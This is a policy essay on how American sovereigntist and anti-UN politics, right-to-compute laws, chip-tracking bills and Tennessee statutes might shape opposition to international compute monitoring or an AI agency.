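The Trump administration has adopted the sovereigntist position on AI almost completely. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to take centralised control of AI (Axios 2025). In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel.

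Kratsios gave a fuller explanation that month at a summit in New Delhi, where he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, White House text). He argued that governance had to be local because people's needs differ, and that an obsession with risk becomes an excuse for "bureaucratic management and centralization". He said it made tyranny more likely in the name of safety, protected established companies and held back poorer countries. He offered those countries "AI sovereignty" built largely on American chips and models, which would leave them dependent on American suppliers.

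The State Department made a similar offer in June, calling it "innovation sovereignty", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the Security Council in September, Kratsios said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His remark echoes the populist movement's old warning about small steps toward world government, but he did not allege that anyone had planned them.

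The administration accepts some monitoring. In June Trump signed an order under which developers can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to powerful models before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. The State Department is also planning a system to record the origin of chips and speed up their shipment, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The system is intended for trade, but some of its records would be useful for a chip register.

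Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the attitude of even China's leader, Xi Jinping. China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China is also setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, probably in Shanghai, and 29 countries have signed the founding agreement. Sovereigntists can reasonably doubt that a body under Beijing's influence would protect liberty.

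Washington has been more willing to deal with Beijing directly. The two governments agreed in September on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) quotes China's account as saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (November 2026) found no such promise in the written statements. Such an understanding creates no inspectors or agency, so it is compatible with the administration's objection to global governance, but it also gives neither country a way to check what the other is doing.

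### Bannon, Beck and the call for a ban

Some of the best-known opponents of globalism want much stricter limits on AI than Trump does. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tegmark helped found, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and Glenn Beck, whose novel about tyranny was based on Agenda 21. Bengio also signed, as did Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Paolo Benanti, a friar who has advised the Vatican on AI.

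The alliance grew in 2026. Bannon took part in a "Pro-Human Assembly" with Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, and Randi Weingarten, the leader of a teachers' union. He and Rice also endorsed a second statement from the institute. *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats* (Greenfield, 2026) attacked the alliance from a conservative position, accusing it of spreading alarm and serving China's interests. Greenfield pointed out that one signatory, the Chinese researcher Xiaohu Zhu, belongs to the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI.

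That group takes its name from a 1946 American proposal to put all dangerous atomic work under an international authority, with no veto over punishments. The Soviet Union rejected it. The group wants a "global federal organization with exclusive control over all potentially dangerous AI research", and suggests the process for creating one could later extend to problems such as climate change. So Greenfield had found people who openly propose a limited form of world government. But the group is small. Bannon and Zhu both signed a different statement, but Bannon did not endorse the group's plan by doing so. The group's claim to have "engaged" Bannon does not show that he agrees with it.

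Bannon and Beck can support a ban without accepting an international agency, because the 2025 statement does not specify who should enforce it. Congress could ban superintelligence in the United States by an ordinary law, but that would not stop a Chinese company from building it. Many of the scientists who signed the statement think only an international agreement could.

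## How the charge could attach to compute monitoring or an AI agency

No international body monitors compute yet, so the best available guide to how American sovereigntists would respond to one is their earlier campaigns. Those campaigns spread when activists had most of six things: a real document with sweeping language, something local to point to, a register of private property, a decision taken without a vote, well-known people to blame, and an organisation with a model bill. Applying these conditions to AI requires inference, and only some of them hold there.

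### Documents, names, votes and registers

Opponents of compute monitoring can quote many documents, but governments wrote few of them, and the most sweeping come from companies, campaigners and philosophers. In June 2026 Anthropic said that slowing AI development would probably be good and promised to help "build the systems that a credible slowdown or pause would require". The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech that quotes this promise, thinks a worldwide pause would fail because rival governments would not trust one another. If a pause did work, the group argued, it would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide" (ICT is information and communications technology), a description that a sovereigntist could use unchanged. The texts that governments have adopted are much milder and non-binding, but Agenda 21 was also non-binding,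 and some states still banned it.

Campaigners can also blame well-known people, since Sam Altman and Dario Amodei made their case to the UN Security Council in person. But both men run companies, so people don't need to believe in a plan for world government to suspect them of wanting to burden smaller rivals.

The complaint about votes is weak for now, because the main American proposal for tracking chips is a bill in Congress. Its supporters do plan to attach it to the annual defence bill, much as House leaders attached REAL ID to a military spending bill in 2005. The complaint would be much stronger if a president made an executive agreement with China without sending it to the Senate. Its strength would probably also depend on which president made the agreement. Very conservative House Republicans have sponsored more measures against the UN under Democratic presidents, so they might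 accept an agreement from Donald Trump that they would fight if a Democrat signed it.

There is no register of AI chips in the United States. If Congress created one, it would resemble the register that gun owners feared from the Arms Trade Treaty, except that tens of millions of Americans own guns and very few own a chip that costs as much as a car. Opponents would therefore need to persuade people that the register would reach their homes. Barkley and Chinault, of the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of technology, ask readers to imagine a family that needs special approval because its home server is too powerful. No government has proposed this, but the example would become less far-fetched if better methods let smaller machines train dangerous systems, because the authorities might eventually want to lower their thresholds.

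### Data centres and their neighbours

Data centres give campaigners a local object far easier to see than a regional plan or an ICLEI membership. However, many people who live near data centres want more control over them. In November 2026 Ohio voters passed all 21 local ballot questions that restricted or banned data centres (Donaldson, 2026, *Data center action one question facing Ohio lawmakers during lame duck*). Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that Google and Microsoft have withdrawn proposals in Indiana and Wisconsin after residents objected to the environmental effects, the strain on the grid and higher electricity bills.

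In Oklahoma, opposition to the UN coexists with support for regulating data centres. In 2024 the state passed a law denying the UN any jurisdiction there. In August 2026 its Republican governor, Kevin Stitt, held a signing ceremony for two laws on large data centres. All the main sponsors were Republicans. According to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Lawmakers Mark Signing of Landmark Data Center Protections* (2026), one law protects other customers from paying for the power and infrastructure that very large users need, and the other strengthens groundwater protection and the reporting of water use. The legislators evidently did not regard reporting requirements as tyranny when their own state imposed them to benefit its residents.

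The greatest difference from the fight over Agenda 21 is who owns the property. The sympathetic figure in that campaign was a farmer or homeowner whom a planner stopped from building. Compute monitoring would apply to some of the richest companies in the world, and the people who feel powerless are the neighbours of their data centres. A rule requiring the companies to disclose their electricity use would give those neighbours information they want. Some populists also fear that data centres will be used to watch them, so they have reason to support limits on the buildings even if they distrust whoever enforces those limits.

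The charge of world government could still gain support among these people in two ways. Opponents could say that the rules would soon cover small businesses and home computers, as Barkley and Chinault do. Or they could say that international approval would protect a data centre from its neighbours' objections, because a company that had satisfied foreign inspectors could tell the county that its site was safe. Nobody seems to have made the second argument prominently, but it would appeal to people where data centres are most unpopular. It would also have some merit if an agreement prevented local governments from setting stricter rules.

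### Right to Compute laws

Montana's Right to Compute law, the first of its kind, is the closest thing to a model bill against compute monitoring, and it does not mention the UN. The governor signed it on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator, sponsored it. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) treats owning and using computers as part of the state constitution's rights to property and free expression. State and local governments may restrict the lawful private use of "computational resources" only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and governments usually lose.

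The definitions are very broad. Computational resources include hardware, software, sensors, networks and anything else that helps process information. Government actions include permits, tests and conditions as well as bans. The act names four interests that count as compelling:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under an AI system's control has a risk management policy
- dealing with fraud and deception
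- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly spread harmful deepfakes
- stopping nuisances that data centres cause, such as noise

The list is not complete, so a court could add the prevention of a catastrophe. The act's preamble mentions industry leaders' concern that some powerful computing may pose a high risk to public safety. An early version required a way to shut down AI systems that control critical infrastructure, but legislators replaced this with a requirement that the operator write a risk management policy. The operator may base the policy on an "internationally recognized" framework, including one from the International Organization for Standardization, and sovereigntists could see this as foreign influence.

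The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings conservative state legislators together with companies to write model bills, offers a *Right to Compute Act* that is nearly identical to Montana's act but omits its separate section on infrastructure. ALEC's model has nine sections but still refers in places to "sections 1 through 7", the range Montana used, so ALEC probably adapted it from the Montana act.

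Montana appears to be the only state that has enacted such a law. New Hampshire's bill went to interim study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026), and the state's House had earlier killed a constitutional amendment on the same subject. A House committee approved Ohio's bill in June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025), but the full House had not passed it by July. South Carolina legislators introduced a bill, and one in Idaho failed in committee.

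Supporters of right-to-compute laws mainly want to stop states from regulating AI. Barkley and Chinault object to California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have put safety duties on developers of models above a certain level of compute, but which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. They concede that its threshold was meant to cover only the largest developers, but argue that it would have made later thresholds easier to impose. Sovereigntists make the same argument about small steps by the UN. Adam Thierer, the R Street Institute analyst who warned in 2023 against global control of AI, said he hoped other states would copy Montana "to counter the fear-based narratives". NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, also supported a right to compute in its testimony, *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026).

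These laws would do little against an international agreement, because they bind only state and local governments, and both Montana's act and ALEC's model disclaim any effect on federal law. A duty to report chips might not count as a restriction on using them. The laws could, however, stop a state from creating its own register or threshold if the state required permission as well as reporting.

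They could also cause conflict between businesses and populists. If Ohio enacted a law like Montana's, a company could argue that a town's ban on data centres restricted its right to compute. The town could cite noise or pollution under the nuisance exception, but higher electricity bills would fit that exception less easily. Critics therefore say, according to Gizmodo, that the laws would mainly benefit large corporations. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* replies that the bill does not excuse harmful conduct. The text supports this, but the law would still be more useful to a company with a billion-dollar data centre than to someone with a laptop.

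### Location checks and "kill switches"

Congress has come much closer to tracking chips abroad than at home. In May 2025 eight House members from both parties introduced a version of the Chip Security Act, Tom Cotton's bill on location checks for exported chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill would allow checks by inspecting the site, having the company attest to the chip's location, or having the chip answer a signal.

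The dispute over "kill switches", which would let someone disable a chip remotely, arose from a more ambitious plan. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he also wanted to prevent unlicensed chips from starting up, but the bill did not include this. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, the draft excluded consumer hardware and prohibited any feature that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also postponed more intrusive measures, such as slowing a chip down remotely, until after a study.

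The objectors had different reasons:

- **Chipmakers:** In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later said that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm this.
- **Nvidia's security staff:** In August 2025 the company argued publicly against kill switches and hidden access because hackers could use them too. This is a better objection to remote shutdown than to a location check, which does not need the power to turn anything off.
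- **China:** In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in chips made for the Chinese market. It cited American calls for tracking features.

The last of these is a sovereignty objection, and it came from Beijing. American conservatives largely disagreed with it. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary published by the Heritage Foundation, whose analysts had opposed the Arms Trade Treaty, supports location checks. Safety advocates also supported the checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund pointed to working prototypes on Nvidia chips and accused trade associations of demanding worldwide validation before allowing the deployment that could provide it.

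The bill gained support after reports of smuggling. On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with the company's chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That day the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, said every chip leaving the country "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". Nvidia had announced three days earlier that it would require some cloud companies abroad to run software that can track processors for American government audits.

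Many conservatives therefore accept compute monitoring when Washington monitors foreigners. This is consistent with sovereigntism, whose adherents object to foreign authority over Americans but not to American authority over others. But a location check that works in Malaysia would also work in the United States. If Congress passes the bill, a later government that wanted a domestic register would already have much of the technology, and opponents could cite the bill as the first step. The exemption for consumer hardware and the ban on disabling chips without due process would address some of their fears, for as long as Congress kept those protections.

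### A request for data in Memphis

Suppose the United States joins an agreement under which governments report the chips and power use of every data centre above a certain size. A federal agency then asks Memphis Light, Gas and Water, the city's utility, for data on xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, which opened a very large data centre in Memphis in 2024. No such agreement exists, and no known ruling applies Tennessee's anti-UN statutes to anything similar. How the statutes would apply must therefore be inferred from their texts and from other cases.

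Tennessee's 2023 law, as amended in 2024, would cover the utility, because the text published by the Tennessee Comptroller applies to cities, utility districts and any public body that a city creates. But its property clause forbids only policies that are traceable to the UN and restrict private property without due process. Reporting how much electricity a company uses would not normally restrict its property. The organisations clause is no more useful to an opponent, because it does not cover federal agencies and probably would not cover a new AI agency.

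The 2025 law looks more relevant because it mentions information. As introduced, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 263* (2025) barred anyone from using mandates of the UN, the World Health Organization or the World Economic Forum "to gather public or private information about this state's citizens or residents". LegiList lists the bill as enacted, and its summary repeats this wording. An opponent would have to show that one of those three bodies had issued the mandate. The law would not cover a US-Chinese agreement or an agency outside the UN. Even if the UN ran the scheme, the utility could answer that it was obeying a federal request and that a company's power use is not information about a citizen.

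The bill as introduced also provided that state and local bodies "must not be compelled" to enforce such mandates or help enforce them. That wording protects a utility that refuses but does not clearly forbid a willing one to cooperate. Whether the utility could refuse would depend mainly on how Washington sought the data:

| How Washington seeks the data | Could the utility refuse? |
|---|---|
| A letter citing only the agreement | Yes, unless the agreement itself operates as law in American courts |
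| A statute ordering state and local officials to inspect data centres | Yes, under the anti-commandeering rule |
| A statute requiring all electric utilities, public and private, to report their largest customers | Probably not |
| A condition on a federal grant | Yes, if it gives up the money |

A general reporting law would probably survive because the anti-commandeering rule mainly protects states from having to govern for the federal government. In *Reno v. Condon* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld federal limits on how states and private companies release drivers' records. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) confirmed that the rule does not apply when Congress evenhandedly regulates an activity that both states and private parties engage in. *Printz*, the handgun case, also left open whether Congress may require states only to provide information. Public utilities already report their sales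 each year to the federal Energy Information Administration.

A Memphis resident could sue the utility under the 2023 law as amended, but would probably lose and have to pay the utility's legal fees. The law is meant to protect private property, but xAI might not be able to sue under it, because it gives that right to "an individual", which normally means a human being. xAI could instead sue the federal agency, arguing that the agency lacked authority or would expose trade secrets. Tennessee could sue if Congress tried to make state officials carry out inspections. If a valid federal statute required the report, federal supremacy would protect the utility from being punished under state law for complying.

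Most of the monitoring could continue even if the utility refused and won. Congress could require xAI to report directly and chipmakers to report their sales. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation, supplies the utility's electricity, and in November 2024 its board approved xAI's request for 150 megawatts, so federal officials would already know a good deal about the site's power use. Tennessee's laws could create a public fight, which might help the campaign, but they could not keep a building that needs as much power as a city secret from the federal government.

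### What polls show

The polls most relevant to such an agreement show support for controls, though their questions differ. In 2024 the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed voters arguments for and against an international agency to regulate large AI projects, then asked for their view. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats supported it. These voters had just read a short, neutral briefing, and they may answer differently after months of hearing that the agency is a world government.

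Other polls leave out the international part. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, released a poll with its October 2025 statement. It found that 30 per cent of American adults thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 per cent thought it should wait for confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds that almost three-quarters supported strong regulation and 5 per cent wanted none. Someone who wants development to wait may still not want foreigners to decide when it can resume.

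The Reagan National Defense Survey, published on 3 December 2026, found that 57 per cent of respondents supported strict federal limits on selling China the best American AI chips and 36 per cent opposed them, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). Some of those who support keeping chips from a rival might oppose an agreement that treated the rival as a partner.

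### Would the charge sink an agreement?

The case that it would begins with the Senate, where 34 members can block a treaty whatever the polls show. Republicans alone had more than enough votes to stop the Arms Trade Treaty. An agreement on compute would also threaten companies with far more money than the gun owners' lobby. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier export bill. A president could avoid the Senate with an executive agreement, but that would confirm the sovereigntists' complaint about consent, and the next president could withdraw. The Trump administration already rejects global governance of AI, so Republicans who opposed an agency would be following their party's leader, whereas many Birchers had to defy theirs.

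One argument that fear of AI would outweigh the charge is that some people have already changed sides. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed the call for a ban, as did Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early Trump supporter. Supporters of smart growth, by contrast, never thought their children might die without it. Nvidia's lobbying also had no lasting effect, since Congress was preparing to pass Banks's new export bill a year later.

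The best evidence for this view comes from earlier Senate votes on treaties. In 1963, while the Birch Society was growing, the Senate approved the partial nuclear test ban by 80 votes to 19. In 1997 it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26, despite opposition from Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. The convention closely resembles a plan for compute monitoring. American companies that make or use certain chemicals above set amounts must report them, and inspectors from an international agency in The Hague can visit their plants. The chemical industry supported the treaty, and the Senate attached 28 conditions, one of which required a search warrant if an owner refused entry.

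Twenty-nine Republicans voted for the chemical treaty, but only eight supported the disability treaty in 2012, so the precedent may no longer hold. Still, it suggests that an AI agreement would have the best chance if it covered a small number of very large sites, had the support of the companies that own them, went through Congress and gave owners a hearing in an American court. An agency would meet nearly all the conditions under which earlier campaigns spread if a president joined it without a vote and its own officials could lower its thresholds.
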